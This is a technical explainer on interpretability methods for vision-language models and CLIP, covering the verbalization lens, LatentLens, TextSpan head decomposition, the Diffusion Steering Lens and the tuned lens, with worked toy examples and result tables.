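Redirecting the heads' attention takes a separate run of the model for every image token. The formula for a head's output in Section 1 offers a shortcut. If a head gives position $j$ an attention weight of 1 and every other position 0, the weighted sum has only one term, and the head writes $W_O W_V x_j$. For a set $\mathcal{O}$ of heads that all attend to $x_j$ in this way, the total output is

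$$\sum_{(l,h)\in\mathcal{O}} W_O^{l,h} W_V^{l,h} x_j = L\,x_j, \qquad L = \sum_{(l,h)\in\mathcal{O}} W_O^{l,h} W_V^{l,h}.$$

The matrix $L$ is the sum of the heads' OV matrices, and one computes it once from the weights. Multiplying any vector by $L$ gives what the heads would write together if they attended to that vector and nothing else. Feucht and colleagues apply $L$ to an internal vector $a$ and then use the ordinary logit lens:

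$$\text{VerbalLens}(a) = \text{LogitLens}(L\,a).$$

They call this the verbalization lens. After one run of the model, two matrix multiplications are enough to decode any saved vector.

The toy vocabulary of Section 2 shows how $L$ can change a reading. Suppose an image token has the vector $(2,3,1)$. Its raw logits are 3 for "dog", 4 for "cat" and 1 for "tree", so the ordinary lens puts "cat" first. Suppose $L$ multiplies the three entries by 2, 1 and 0.01, which gives $(4, 3, 0.01)$. The logits become 4.01 for "dog", 3.01 for "cat" and −1 for "tree". The heads respond strongly to the first entry and barely to the third, so the new lens puts "dog" first.

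Unlike real redirection, the shortcut lets a head from layer 30 attend to a vector from layer 0, which can't happen in the model. Feucht and colleagues suggest that it may still work because earlier research found that the order of a language model's layers is largely interchangeable. The shortcut also decodes the heads' output immediately, while in the model later layers would process it first.

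The formula also leaves out the normalisation at the start of each layer. That normalisation's scale doesn't matter, because the final normalisation cancels it (Section 2), but its learned weights could change the ranking of words unless one first multiplies them into each head's value matrix.

This lens makes Qwen3-VL-8B's image tokens readable at layer 0, where the raw lens gives mostly noise. For example, a patch of sky decodes to "cloud".

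### Which objects are present, and where

Feucht and colleagues tested the lens on object detection with COCO categories whose names are single tokens. For each category, they used 512 images containing the object and 512 without it (128 of each for LLaVA-NeXT-34B). An image's score was the highest probability of the category's name across all its image tokens at a particular layer.

With the raw lens, images with the object scored clearly higher on average than images without it, but only in the late layers. The verbalization lens separated the two groups at all depths, and its advantage was largest in the early and middle layers. A version of $L$ built from every head had a weaker effect, so the choice of heads matters.

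Probabilities depend heavily on scale (Section 2), so part of this gap could come from a more sharply peaked softmax. AUROC avoids this problem because it depends only on the order of the scores. The verbalization lens had a nearly perfect AUROC at every layer. The raw lens also did better than expected from its probabilities, particularly in the Qwen models, so it could recover some of the information in early layers too.

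Locating the object proved much harder. The researchers tested this on 1,216 image-category pairs from 512 COCO images. They scored each image token by the highest probability of the category's name across the layers, and marked the token as part of the object if its score exceeded a threshold chosen on 128 other images. mIoU is the number of tokens in both the marked and true regions divided by the number in either, averaged over the pairs. mAP measures how well the scores rank the object's tokens above the others across all thresholds.

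| Model and measure | Raw logit lens | Lens built from random heads | Verbalization lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, mIoU | 0.161 | 0.167 | 0.190 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, mAP | 0.374 | 0.302 | 0.407 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, mIoU | 0.223 | 0.157 | 0.249 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, mAP | 0.462 | 0.224 | 0.463 |

About 15.7% of the tokens belong to the target object, so marking every token would give an mIoU of roughly 0.16. The raw lens gets the same score on the larger model, and the verbalization lens scores only 0.03 higher. On the smaller model, the two lenses have nearly the same mAP.

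Detection needs only one high-scoring token anywhere in the image, even in the background, while localisation requires the object's tokens to score high and all the others to score low. The localisation test also takes the maximum across layers, so the raw lens benefits from the late layers, where it works well, and the verbalization lens loses much of the advantage of its early readings. The results support using the verbalization lens to identify which objects the image tokens represent, and from which layer, but it is only slightly better at showing where the objects are.

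Feucht and colleagues suggest that tokens storing information about the whole image may partly explain the poor localisation. Image encoders are known to produce "register tokens", background patches with unusually long vectors that seem to hold general information. One possible register token in Qwen3-VL-8B decoded to "outdoors", which describes the whole photograph rather than the patch.

Neo and colleagues saw something similar in LLaVA-1.5. In the readout, numbers that seemed to count the apples in a picture appeared at background tokens. Replacing those tokens barely changed the model's description, and some of the numbers still appeared afterwards. The language model had apparently added them at those positions using information from other tokens.

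Replacing the register tokens also had little effect on object identification, as the first table in this section shows. But each image had only about three of them, and replacing five tokens chosen by gradients had a similarly small effect, so the test doesn't show that register tokens are unimportant.

### Comparing image tokens with words in context

Both lenses described so far compare a vector with the same fixed list of vocabulary rows, whatever layer the vector comes from. *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) replaces that list with vectors of words in real sentences. It runs the language model on 2.99 million captions and saves the words' vectors at eight layers. To interpret an image token, it finds the saved vectors with the highest cosine similarity to the token's vector. A token on a church tower might match "clocks" in the caption "stone tower with gold clocks".

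The main experiments pair each of three language models with each of three image encoders, training only the adapter between them. Six ready-made VLMs bring the total to 15 models. GPT-5 judged the five best-matching words for each patch against the patch and its surroundings. A token counted as interpretable if at least one word named something visible there, expressed a related idea or described something elsewhere in the image. Averaged over models and layers, 68% of tokens were interpretable with LatentLens, 32% when compared with the model's input embeddings, and 24% with the logit lens.

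GPT-5's verdicts agreed substantially with human ones on 1,020 cases (Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, was 0.68), but the standard is lenient. Captions of everyday scenes contain many words such as "tree" and "man", which could easily match something in a photograph by chance. In a test on three models, 58% of tokens were interpretable with a random 0.1% of the saved vectors, compared with 72% with the full collection. Judging the same words against a different photograph would show how much of the score comes from chance matches.

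A lens built from the unembedding matrix, such as the logit lens, can also show what might follow a token instead of what the token represents. At one image token in a picture of text, LatentLens returned "couch", the word in the picture, while the logit lens returned "potato", a plausible next word (as in "couch potato").

LatentLens works less well on some large models. It made only 33% to 35% of tokens interpretable in Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B, compared with 86% in Molmo-7B and 78% in Molmo-72B. Feucht and colleagues compared it with the verbalization lens, using the same kind of judge on one patch from each of 100 images. The verbalization lens scored 40.5 percentage points higher on LLaVA-NeXT-34B and about the same on the other three models. Krojer is an author of both papers, so the comparison isn't fully independent, but he had no obvious reason to favour the newer method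 over his own.

The verbalization lens also takes fewer resources to set up. It needs only the heads' weights and a set of word pictures for choosing the heads, while the full LatentLens collection takes about 13 hours to build and 26 GB to store for each language model. LatentLens has the advantage of returning whole words and sentences. Krojer and colleagues did not test whether the model uses the information LatentLens recovers.

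### Replacing an object inside the model

To test whether the directions their lens reads affect a model's description of a picture, Feucht and colleagues tried to make Qwen3-VL describe one object as another by editing its image tokens. This requires running the lens backwards, from a word to the direction in an image token that the heads would turn into that word. The obvious choice for this direction is $v_c = L^{-1}u_c$, where $u_c$ is the unembedding row for the concept $c$.

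The full inverse has no effect in practice. $L$ stretches vectors a lot in some directions and hardly at all in many others, by amounts given by its singular values. Inverting $L$ turns very small singular values into very large ones, so directions that the heads barely use dominate $v_c$.

In the toy example, $L$ multiplies the three entries by 2, 1 and 0.01, and the row for "dog" is $(1,0,1)$. Applying the full inverse of $L$ to this row gives $(0.5, 0, 100)$, which lies almost entirely along the third entry. Removing this direction from the image token $(2,3,1)$ leaves about $(2, 3, -0.01)$, so the first entry, which made the heads write "dog", barely changes.

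The researchers therefore use a pseudo-inverse that keeps only the $k$ largest singular values. They choose the smallest $k$ whose squared singular values make up more than 60% of the total. In the toy example, this keeps only the first direction and gives $v_{\text{dog}} = (0.5,0,0)$. Removing it from the image token leaves $(0,3,1)$, and the heads no longer write "dog".

To exchange one concept for another, they edit each image token's vector $a$ at every layer:

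$$a' = a - \lambda v_{\text{rem}} + \alpha\lambda v_{\text{add}}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{a\cdot v_{\text{rem}}}{\|v_{\text{rem}}\|^2}.$$

The number $\lambda$ measures how much of the old concept the token contains. If the token contains none of it, $\lambda$ is close to zero and the edit does almost nothing, so nobody has to mark the object's position by hand.

Setting $\alpha$ to 1 gives the new concept the same coefficient the old one had, but the edits worked better with larger values. Feucht and colleagues think this is probably because the image token still holds information about the old object outside the direction they removed. For example, after they replaced "hare" with "cucumber", Qwen3-VL-8B described a "Snowshoe cucumber". But too large a value damages the captions, which lost many unrelated details when $\alpha$ was 10.

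With $\alpha = 4$, Qwen3-VL-2B described an ant as an iPod with a "reddish-brown finish" resting on a plant stem. Qwen3-VL-8B described a tractor as a revolver modified to look like a classic car, apparently to account for the wheels and licence plate. The researchers also edited 256 random ImageNet images and had another model rate the captions. Editing with $L$ worked better than adding and subtracting the unembedding rows directly and did little harm to the rest of each caption.

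This is stronger evidence than a readable word list, because changing the directions changes the model's answers about objects that contain no text. It doesn't show that the verbalization heads carry the change to the answer, since every other head and MLP also receives the edited vectors. Repeating the edit with the verbalization heads disabled would help settle whether they do.

### Do image tokens align with language from the first layer?

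The layer-0 readings contradict an earlier view that image tokens come to resemble language only in the middle of the network. Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) made a careful case for that view in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*. They joined a frozen CLIP encoder to a frozen text model, Gemma-2-2b-it, and trained only a linear adapter between them. The language model could not develop new features for images, so the adapter had to use the model's existing ones.

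Venhoff and colleagues examined the image tokens with sparse autoencoders, networks that rebuild an internal vector from a small number of features. Other researchers had trained these autoencoders on text and written a short description of each feature. If an image token resembles text at a given layer, that layer's autoencoder should rebuild it accurately from few features, and the descriptions of those features should match the picture. All three measures converged at around layer 18 of 26. Venhoff and colleagues concluded that the image encoder's output is misaligned with the language model's early layers.

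Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026), in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, argue the opposite. They take the vector of a word such as "Jupiter" at one layer of Gemma 3 4B, then adjust the pixels of a grey image until its image tokens at that layer point in a similar direction. If GPT-5 recognises Jupiter in the result, the word's vector must have contained information about what Jupiter looks like.

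With a hint about the category, GPT-5 recognised more than half of the animals and activities and about 70% of the seasons at layer 1. Guessing among the four seasons would be right about a quarter of the time. Without hints, it reliably recognised only animals. It failed on famous people and nationalities at every layer. A failure is weak evidence, though, because the optimisation may not have found a suitable image.

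Recognition fell sharply at layers 15 and 20 of Gemma 3, where the older view would predict good alignment. The same test with animals on InternVL 3 8B showed no such fall, so the fall may be specific to Gemma 3. Wybitul and colleagues also compared the words "apple" and "orange" with 100 real photographs of each fruit. In the early and late layers of Gemma 3, each word was more similar to photographs of its own fruit than to those of the other.

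The methods compare image tokens with different things:

| Study | What the image token is compared with | Earliest agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Venhoff and colleagues | Text features at the same layer | Around layer 18 of 26 |
| Wybitul and colleagues | A word's vector at the same layer, after centring both | Layer 1, for some categories |
| Krojer and colleagues | Words in context, from any of several layers | The input to the language model |
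| Feucht and colleagues | Unembedding rows, after multiplication by $L$ | Layer 0 |

Centring subtracts the average of 100 words from the word's vector, and the average for a plain grey image from the image tokens. Suppose, in two dimensions, that the text vectors are $(10,1)$ for "dog" and $(10,-1)$ for "cat", while the image tokens are $(-5,1)$ for a dog and $(-5,-1)$ for a cat. The image token for a dog points almost directly away from the word "dog", and an autoencoder trained on text would rebuild it badly. Subtracting the text average $(10,0)$ and the image average $(-5,0)$ turns both dog vectors into $(0,1)$. The difference between dog and cat can therefore have the same direction in image tokens as in text, even when the two groups lie far apart.

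Krojer and colleagues found that image tokens in early layers most resemble text from the middle of the network, typically layers 8 to 16. With one combination of encoder and language model, image tokens from every layer were closest to text from layer 16. So an autoencoder trained on layer-1 text could fail on an early-layer image token even though the token's content is easy to describe in words.

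The same study found that image tokens change little across layers. The agreement that Venhoff and colleagues measured in late layers could therefore come largely from changes in the text vectors, which move closer to the image tokens as the model adds context to each word. This would also help explain why the verbalization lens works at layer 0, because late heads that attend to an image token would receive much the same vector as the one at layer 0.

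The two sides measure different things, so both main findings can be true. Image tokens carry information about objects from the start, in directions related to words, but they don't resemble ordinary text tokens at the same layer until later in the model. The early readings are evidence against the stronger claim that the first layers receive visual information in a form unrelated to language. Differences between the models could still explain some of the disagreement. Running both the autoencoder test and the centred comparison on one model would separate those differences from the effects of the methods.

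### Training image tokens to be readable

Esmaeilkhani and Latecki change the model instead of the lens. They add a term to the training objective, the Logit Lens Loss, that rewards image tokens for decoding to the name of what they show. Let $P$ be the set of image tokens and $P'$ the tokens inside a box around a cat. If $p_s$ is the probability of "cat" when the lens decodes token $s$ after the last layer, the loss is

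$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LLL}} = -\frac{1}{|P'|}\sum_{s\in P'}\log p_s \;-\; \frac{1}{|P\setminus P'|}\sum_{s\in P\setminus P'}\log(1-p_s).$$

The first term raises the probability of "cat" inside the box, and the second lowers it outside. The researchers multiplied this loss by 0.5 and added it to the usual loss for predicting the next word. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-1.5-7B with and without the added loss.

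| Measure | Original model | Usual fine-tuning | With Logit Lens Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap of lens map with object, RefCOCO (Qwen) | 63.2% | 65.1% | 71.2% |
| Overlap of lens map with object, RefCOCOg (Qwen) | 53.2% | 54.5% | 65.9% |
| POPE accuracy (Qwen) | 86.8% | 90.5% | 93.9% |
| POPE accuracy (LLaVA) | 86.2% | 90.0% | 92.4% |
| Median error when pointing at an object (LLaVA) | 13.6 pixels | 13.0 pixels | 9.2 pixels |

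RefCOCO and RefCOCOg pair COCO images with phrases that each pick out one object. The probability of an object's name inside the object's box, relative to the whole image, also rose about threefold. The improvement on POPE comes partly from training on similar questions about COCO images. When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen only on RefCOCO, its POPE accuracy was 86.3% without the extra loss and 87.9% with it, which is only about one point above the original model's accuracy.

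Esmaeilkhani and Latecki attribute the poor lens maps of ordinary models to mixing between image and text tokens, which they say makes image tokens lose their local content. This explanation is doubtful for the models they use. The image comes before the question, so information from the question can't reach the image tokens (Section 1). Text tokens can copy information from image tokens, but this doesn't remove it from the image tokens.

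A simpler explanation is that ordinary training does not push these vectors to be readable. No head attends to an image token's vector after the last layer, so its final form doesn't affect the answer, and the usual loss doesn't score the word it would predict. The Logit Lens Loss can still change answers, because making the final vector readable also changes the weights of earlier layers.

The original Qwen2.5-VL-7B answers 86.8% of POPE questions correctly, although Esmaeilkhani and Latecki describe its lens maps as sparse and confusing. An unreadable image token is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't represent an object. The verbalization lens supports this, since it finds objects in the Qwen3-VL models that the raw lens misses in early layers. In a model trained with the new loss, a clear map comes partly from the labelled boxes used in training, and it shows little about how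 models without that training represent the same picture.

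## Reading heads inside the image encoder

Image tokens already carry information about objects when they enter the language model (Section 5), so the image encoder must do part of the work of recognising a dog. The encoder is usually a vision transformer, which has layers of heads and MLPs like a language model, except that every patch can attend to every other patch. It doesn't produce words and has no unembedding matrix, so the logit lens doesn't work on it directly. LLaVA-1.5 uses CLIP's image encoder, and CLIP's text encoder can serve as a substitute for the unembedding matrix.

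### Comparing a head with a sentence

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, trained together on captioned pictures. Each encoder returns one vector per input. Training increases the cosine similarity between a picture's vector and the vector of its own caption, and reduces its similarity to the vectors of other captions. To classify a photograph, one encodes sentences such as "An image of a dog" and "An image of a cat", and picks the one whose vector is most similar to the picture's. The sentence vectors play the same role as the rows of an unembedding matrix, but the vocabulary is open-ended because the text encoder accepts any sentence.

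The picture's vector comes from the class token, an extra learned token that passes through the encoder alongside the patches. After the last layer, a projection matrix $P$ maps the class token's vector into the space shared with text. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, split this vector into parts in the same way that direct logit attribution splits a logit:

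$$M(I) = P\,x_{\text{cls}}^0 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} P\left(\sum_h o_{\text{cls}}^{l,h} + m_{\text{cls}}^l\right).$$

Here $M(I)$ is the vector for image $I$, and the other symbols are those of Section 1, taken at the class token. The researchers absorb the scale of the final normalisation into $P$. Each head's output is itself a sum over the positions it attends to, and the part that comes from position $j$ is

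$$c_j^{l,h} = A_{\text{cls},j}^{l,h}\; P\, W_O^{l,h} W_V^{l,h}\, x_j^{l-1}.$$

Adding these terms over all positions gives the contribution of one head, while adding them over all heads and layers gives the contribution of one patch. Both contributions are vectors in the shared space, so the dot product of either one with the vector for "An image of a dog" measures how much it moves the image's representation towards that description. In *Debiasing CLIP*, Yeo, Mao and colleagues (2025) call this calculation the logit lens for a CLIP head. They also subtract the score of a rival class, which here would mean subtracting the score for "cat" from the score for "dog".

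### Which layers contribute directly

Gandelsman and colleagues used mean ablation to find which parts of the sum matter. They replaced a component's direct contribution with its average over the ImageNet validation set, then measured CLIP's accuracy at classifying ImageNet images. Replacing the contributions of all the MLPs reduced accuracy from 75.3% to 74.1% in ViT-L/14, a 24-layer encoder, and by 1.7 to 3.2 points in a larger and a smaller encoder. Replacing the contributions of all the attention layers except the last four also had little effect, but replacing those of the last four too reduced accuracy drastically.

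The early layers and the MLPs are necessary, because the ablation removes only their direct contributions and the late heads still take input from them.

### Finding descriptions for a head

The researchers then looked for sentences that describe each of the 64 heads in the last four layers of ViT-L/14. They asked ChatGPT for general descriptions of images, with extra examples for patterns such as colours and letters, and obtained a pool of 3,498. Their algorithm, TextSpan, works as follows:

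1. Run the encoder on many images and collect the head's contribution to each.
2. Take the dot product of every description with every contribution, and choose the description whose dot products vary most from image to image.
3. Remove the chosen direction from all the contributions and from all the other descriptions, then return to step 2.

Using the variance excludes anything the head writes equally for every picture. Suppose a head contributes $(5,2)$ for red objects and $(5,-2)$ for blue ones, and the vectors are $(1,0)$ for "a photograph" and $(0,1)$ for "a red object". The dot products with "a photograph" are always 5, so their variance is zero. Those with "a red object" are 2 and −2, so TextSpan chooses that description, whereas a ranking by average would choose "a photograph". Step 3 then keeps near-synonyms such as "a scarlet object" from filling the list. *The Geometry of Meaning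 in Neural Manifolds* identifies TextSpan as a slightly modified version of matching pursuit, the algorithm behind Head Pursuit (Section 3).

Many of the resulting lists centre on a single property. The labels in the table are the researchers' own, except in the last row.

| Head of ViT-L/14 | Label | Some of its top descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 22, head 1 | Shapes | "A semicircular arch", "An isosceles triangle", "An oval" |
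| Layer 22, head 11 | Colours | "A charcoal gray color", "Sepia-toned photograph" |
| Layer 21, head 11 | Geographic locations | "Photo captured in the Arizona desert", "Picture taken in Cyprus" |
| Layer 23, head 10 | Counting | "Image with six subjects", "An image of the number 3" |
| Layer 22, head 8 | Letters | "A photo with the letter V", "A photo with the letter F" |
| Layer 21, head 4 | None obvious | "An image with dogs", "A picture of a bridge", "A photo with the letter R" |

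(Layers count from zero, so layer 23 is the last.)

To check how much the descriptions capture, Gandelsman and colleagues kept only the part of each head's contribution that lies in the space spanned by its descriptions, and replaced everything else in the sum with averages. With 60 descriptions per head, accuracy was 72.8%, close to the original 75.3%. This is limited evidence for the descriptions because a head in ViT-L/14 has 64 value entries, so its output can vary in only about 64 dimensions, and 60 different directions cover most of that range whatever they mean. The comparison with other sets of directions is stronger evidence, since the ChatGPT descriptions gave higher accuracy than common English words or random vectors at every size tested, starting from ten per head.

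### Removing heads tied to a misleading cue

Waterbirds is a dataset of water birds and land birds pasted onto backgrounds of water or land. CLIP tends to rely on the background, so it often classifies a land bird over water as a water bird. Gandelsman and colleagues used the TextSpan lists to mark by hand the heads that seemed to represent locations, then replaced those heads' direct contributions with averages. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The worst group is the combination of bird and background with the lowest accuracy, and the random column shows the best result from five attempts with ten random heads.

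| Encoder | Worst group, original | Worst group, random heads | Worst group, location heads | All pictures, original | All pictures, location heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 45.6 | 52.3 | 57.5 | 76.7 | 83.8 |
| ViT-L/14 | 47.7 | 57.7 | 72.9 | 73.1 | 84.2 |
| ViT-H/14 | 37.2 | 37.0 | 43.3 | 77.0 | 84.1 |

In ViT-L/14, nearly all the improvement was for birds on the wrong background, and accuracy for water birds on water fell by only one point. In ViT-H/14, that accuracy fell from 69.8% to 62.3%, as expected if the background had been helping. The best random set also raised ViT-L/14's worst-group accuracy by ten points, so a smaller gain than Gandelsman and colleagues obtained would have been weak evidence about the labels.

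### Tracing a description to patches

Adding up the contributions by patch gives a map of where the evidence for a description enters the class token. The researchers scored every patch against a sentence naming the object, subtracted the average map over all ImageNet classes, and marked patches above a threshold as part of the object. On 4,276 ImageNet pictures with hand-drawn outlines, this classified 75.2% of pixels correctly, compared with 70.3% for the gradient-based method GradCAM. The mean overlap with the true regions was 54.5%, compared with 43.8% for raw attention weights. This fits the point in Section 1 that attention without the OV matrix is a poor guide to what a head transmits.

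One can also make such a map for a single head and description. For a picture of Paris, the description that best matched one location head was "Photo taken in Paris, France", and the patches that contributed to the match showed the Eiffel Tower.

### What later work confirmed and corrected

The strongest confirmation comes from a method that doesn't run the encoder on any images. *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026) uses singular value decomposition to split a head's OV matrix into pairs of input and output directions. When the input direction is present, the head writes the output direction with a strength given by the singular value. The paper projects the output directions into the shared space and describes each as a sum of a few concepts with positive weights, favouring concepts that are related to one another.

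Both studies used the same version of ViT-L/14, so their descriptions can be compared head by head. TextSpan's list for head 7 in layer 22 includes all four seasons, and the head's strongest output direction decodes to "late december" and "winterwear". For head 4 in layer 20, the top TextSpan description is "Image with a pair of subjects", and the strongest direction decodes to "two girls" and "doublepack". One direction of the location head in layer 21 decodes to beaches and places in southern California. Because the new method uses no images and a different list of concepts, these matches are unlikely to come from the ImageNet pictures or the ChatGPT sentences. However, the weights alone don't show how often a head uses a direction on real pictures.

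Gentile and colleagues also repeated the Waterbirds test, setting contributions to zero instead of their average. Removing the heads that TextSpan identifies raised worst-group accuracy from 47.9% to 68.0%. Removing only the directions related to backgrounds, and keeping the rest of each head, raised it to 70.6%. The effect therefore replicates, and the small extra gain suggests that removing a whole head discards some useful information.

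Fewer heads have clear roles than the best examples suggest. *Pruning the Paradox* (Madasu, Lal and Howard, 2025) applied TextSpan to the last four layers of six CLIP models and had ChatGPT label each head. Three other language models then judged whether each of the head's top five descriptions fitted the label. All five fitted in 17% to 33% of heads, depending on the CLIP model. These figures may be too high, since some labels are as broad as "Descriptions" or "Subjects".

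Madasu and colleagues then disabled heads entirely, which also removes their effects on later layers. In one ViT-B/16 model, accuracy at naming the country where a photograph was taken fell from 22.8% to 14.1% when they disabled the location heads, but changed little when they disabled heads with unrelated labels. Disabling heads with consistent descriptions usually reduced accuracy more than disabling heads with inconsistent ones. One exception was another ViT-B/16 model tested on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles, where accuracy fell from 82.8% to 78.9% without the consistent heads and to 75.4% without the inconsistent ones.

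Some lists are unclear partly because an encoder has far fewer heads than there are concepts. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) makes this argument for a convolutional version of CLIP, and divides the model's output more finely, into contributions from pairs of one neuron and one head. *DeAR* (2026) uses TextSpan to decide which heads to adapt to a new task. It measures how far each head's descriptions concentrate on one kind of property, such as colour or shape, and classifies heads with intermediate scores as "mixed".

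Yeo and colleagues also find labelling heads by hand slow and often inconclusive, so they compare pictures instead. For each picture of a bird on the wrong background, they record which head contributes most to the right class over the wrong one, or least against it. They treat a head as tied to the background if it ranks first in a larger share of the misclassified pictures than of the correctly classified ones. Using this method requires knowing, or guessing, which pictures have a misleading background.

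TextSpan depends on CLIP's text encoder, which most vision transformers lack. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* extends the approach by learning a linear map from another encoder's components into CLIP's space.

### Turning a head's output into a picture

For a vision transformer trained to classify images, the logit lens can use the classifier's final matrix, which has one row per class. A head that writes "striped" or "seen from above" then appears only as a mixture of class labels such as "zebra" and "tiger". Takatsuki, Joseph and colleagues (2025) argue in *Decoding Vision Transformers* that visual information is much richer than such labels, and they decode it into images instead.

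The starting point was Diffusion Lens, an existing method that passes an intermediate vector through the final normalisation and then into an image generator. It produced pictures that began to resemble the input around layer 30 when applied to the residual stream of a 48-layer CLIP encoder. For single heads, the pictures were mostly similar to each other and had little to do with the input.

Their own method, the Diffusion Steering Lens, isolates one head's direct effect in four steps:

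1. Run the encoder on the photograph and on an image of random noise, saving every head and MLP output from both runs.
2. In the noise run, replace the chosen head's output $o^*$ with $o^* + \alpha(o - o^*)$, where $o$ is its output for the photograph. The researchers set $\alpha$ to 100.
3. Keep the outputs of all later heads and MLPs at their values from the noise run, so that they can't respond to the change.
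4. Give the encoder's final vector to Kandinsky 2.2, an image generator that takes vectors from this encoder as input.

Because nothing downstream changes in response, the final residual stream is that of the noise run plus $\alpha(o - o^*)$. The subtraction removes the part of the head's output that is the same for every input, much as TextSpan's use of variance does, which may explain why the new pictures differ more from head to head. With $\alpha$ at 100, the head's vector probably dominates the sum before normalisation. The picture would then show the direction of the head's output but little about its size, a limitation shared with the ordinary logit lens (Section 2).

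Takatsuki and colleagues tested the method by removing heads. Removing a head should change the encoder's output more if the head's picture resembles the input than if it is unrelated. The results generally followed this pattern, more strongly than with Diffusion Lens, but removing some heads whose pictures closely resembled the input had little effect. The researchers suggest that other heads compensated.

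In the second test, they pasted an object such as a flower onto ImageNet photographs and asked LLaVA-NeXT whether each head's picture clearly showed it. Removing the "yes" heads, starting from the last layer, moved the encoder's output back towards its output for the original photograph. This worked better than removing the same number of random "no" heads from each layer, and nearly as well as choosing heads directly by their effect on the output. This is good evidence that the pictures identify heads that carry information about the pasted object, although the study used only eight photographs. The researchers also warn that steering may alter the content of the vector and that the generator can add details, so a petal in the picture may not correspond to anything the head wrote.

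### From the class token to a generative model

All these readings concern the class token, CLIP's summary of the whole picture, whereas LLaVA discards that token and passes the patch vectors to its adapter. A head labelled as a colour head writes colour information into the class token but may write something else into a patch. It uses the same OV matrix at both positions, so the directions that Gentile and colleagues extract from the weights are available at both. However, its attention weights are different at a patch, so it moves a different mixture of content there.

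The finding that MLPs contribute little directly can't be assumed to hold for patch vectors either, because nobody measured their contribution there. The Waterbirds repair also leaves the patch vectors unchanged, because Gandelsman and colleagues changed only what the location heads add to the final class token. A VLM using that encoder would receive the same image tokens as before.

The readings do let us infer something about what the patch vectors contain. If a head in layer 23 gets colour from the patches it attends to, the vectors entering that layer must hold colour in a form that one matrix can extract. By default, LLaVA-1.5 takes its patch vectors from just before the encoder's last layer, so its adapter receives the same vectors that the last layer's heads use. The adapter could still discard the colour, or the language model could fail to use it. The head numbers in the table above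 don't apply to LLaVA-1.5, because it uses OpenAI's version of CLIP and the numbers come from a separately trained model.

Testing whether an encoder head matters to a VLM's answer would require removing the head's output at the patch positions and running the language model on the result. Without a colour head's output, the model should be worse at naming the colour of a dog's collar but still recognise the dog. Removing heads in the encoder's last layer would not change LLaVA-1.5's answers, whatever those heads do in CLIP, because their output never reaches the adapter.

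## How a readout can mislead

The logit lens and direct logit attribution both connect a head's output straight to the vocabulary, ignoring what later layers do with it. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write this assumption out. Let $x^l$ be the residual stream after layer $l$ and $F^k$ everything that layer $k$ adds to it. The model's logits are

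$$y = W_U\,\text{norm}\left(x^l + \sum_{k=l+1}^{L} F^k\right),$$

and the logit lens replaces the sum with zero. A head readout also drops the rest of $x^l$. This goes wrong if later layers translate, use or cancel what the head wrote. Other errors come from the way people read word lists.

### Middle layers with different coordinates

The lens works reasonably well on GPT-2, but Belrose and colleagues found that it fails on several other text models. On one passage given to GPT-Neo-2.7B, it produced nothing interpretable before layer 21, even when modified to keep the model's last layer. In BLOOM and a small OPT model, the top word in more than half the layers was often the input token instead of a plausible next word. In a VLM, the same fault could make "dog" the top word at the "dog" position in "Is there a dog in the image?", whatever the picture shows.

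The lens can also be biased towards certain words regardless of the input. Researchers measured this by averaging the lens's probabilities over many texts and comparing them with the average of the model's final probabilities. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the KL divergence between the two, which is zero for identical distributions, was 4 to 5 bits at most layers. The final outputs of two Pythia models, one 75 times the size of the other, differed by only 0.0068 bits. The same comparison at a VLM's answer position would show which words its readouts favour by default.

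Belrose and colleagues give two reasons for these failures. Later layers may add something that is far from zero on average, and the lens leaves it out. The coordinates also drift from layer to layer, partly because a few dimensions with extreme values appear in some layers and not in others. The tuned lens corrects for both with a learned matrix and a learned constant vector for each layer:

$$\text{TunedLens}_l(x) = \text{LogitLens}(A_l x + b_l).$$

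Training keeps the model frozen and adjusts $A_l$ and $b_l$ to bring the decoded distribution as close as possible to the model's final one. Training a full set took under an hour on eight GPUs. For a model as wide as Qwen2.5-VL-7B, each $A_l$ would have about 12.8 million entries, far fewer than an *Attention Lens*-type lens would need (Section 3).

The tuned lens had much lower bias than the logit lens and predicted the next token better in every model family tested, up to 20 billion parameters. A lens trained on LLaMA 13B also worked nearly as well on Vicuna 13B, a fine-tuned version of LLaMA. A lens trained on the text model inside a VLM might therefore still work at text positions, but it might not work on image tokens, because its training would not have included any.

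Like other trained decoders, the tuned lens could supply a connection that the model doesn't make (Section 3). Belrose and colleagues reduce this risk by training it on the model's own predictions instead of the correct answers. They also found the directions in the residual stream that influenced the lens's output most, and replaced the model's activation along each one with its average. In layer 18 of Pythia 410M, a direction's influence on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89.

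That result shows that the lens and the model depend on the same directions, but the lens may still turn them into the wrong words. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a middle layer might represent "spider", but training rewards the tuned lens for decoding that vector as "8", the model's eventual answer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a study of Anthropic's Claude models, reports that the tuned lens tends to skip ahead to the output on prompts with an unstated intermediate step, and that it was less useful than the plain logit lens for inspecting such steps.

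The constant $b_l$ stands for the average output of later layers, so it is the same for every head in a layer. If a head writes little, its tuned readout will mostly show $b_l$. Leaving $b_l$ out avoids this, but $A_l$ was still fitted to complete residual streams, and a single head's output may be quite different.

### Heads that write for later components

A later MLP can turn a head's unreadable output into the answer (Section 1). The toy vocabulary of Section 2 gives an example of such an output. Its rows are $(1,0,1)$ for "dog", $(0,1,1)$ for "cat" and $(-1,1,0)$ for "tree". If a head writes $(1,1,-1)$ at the answer position, its dot product with every row is zero, so the logit lens gives all three words the same score.

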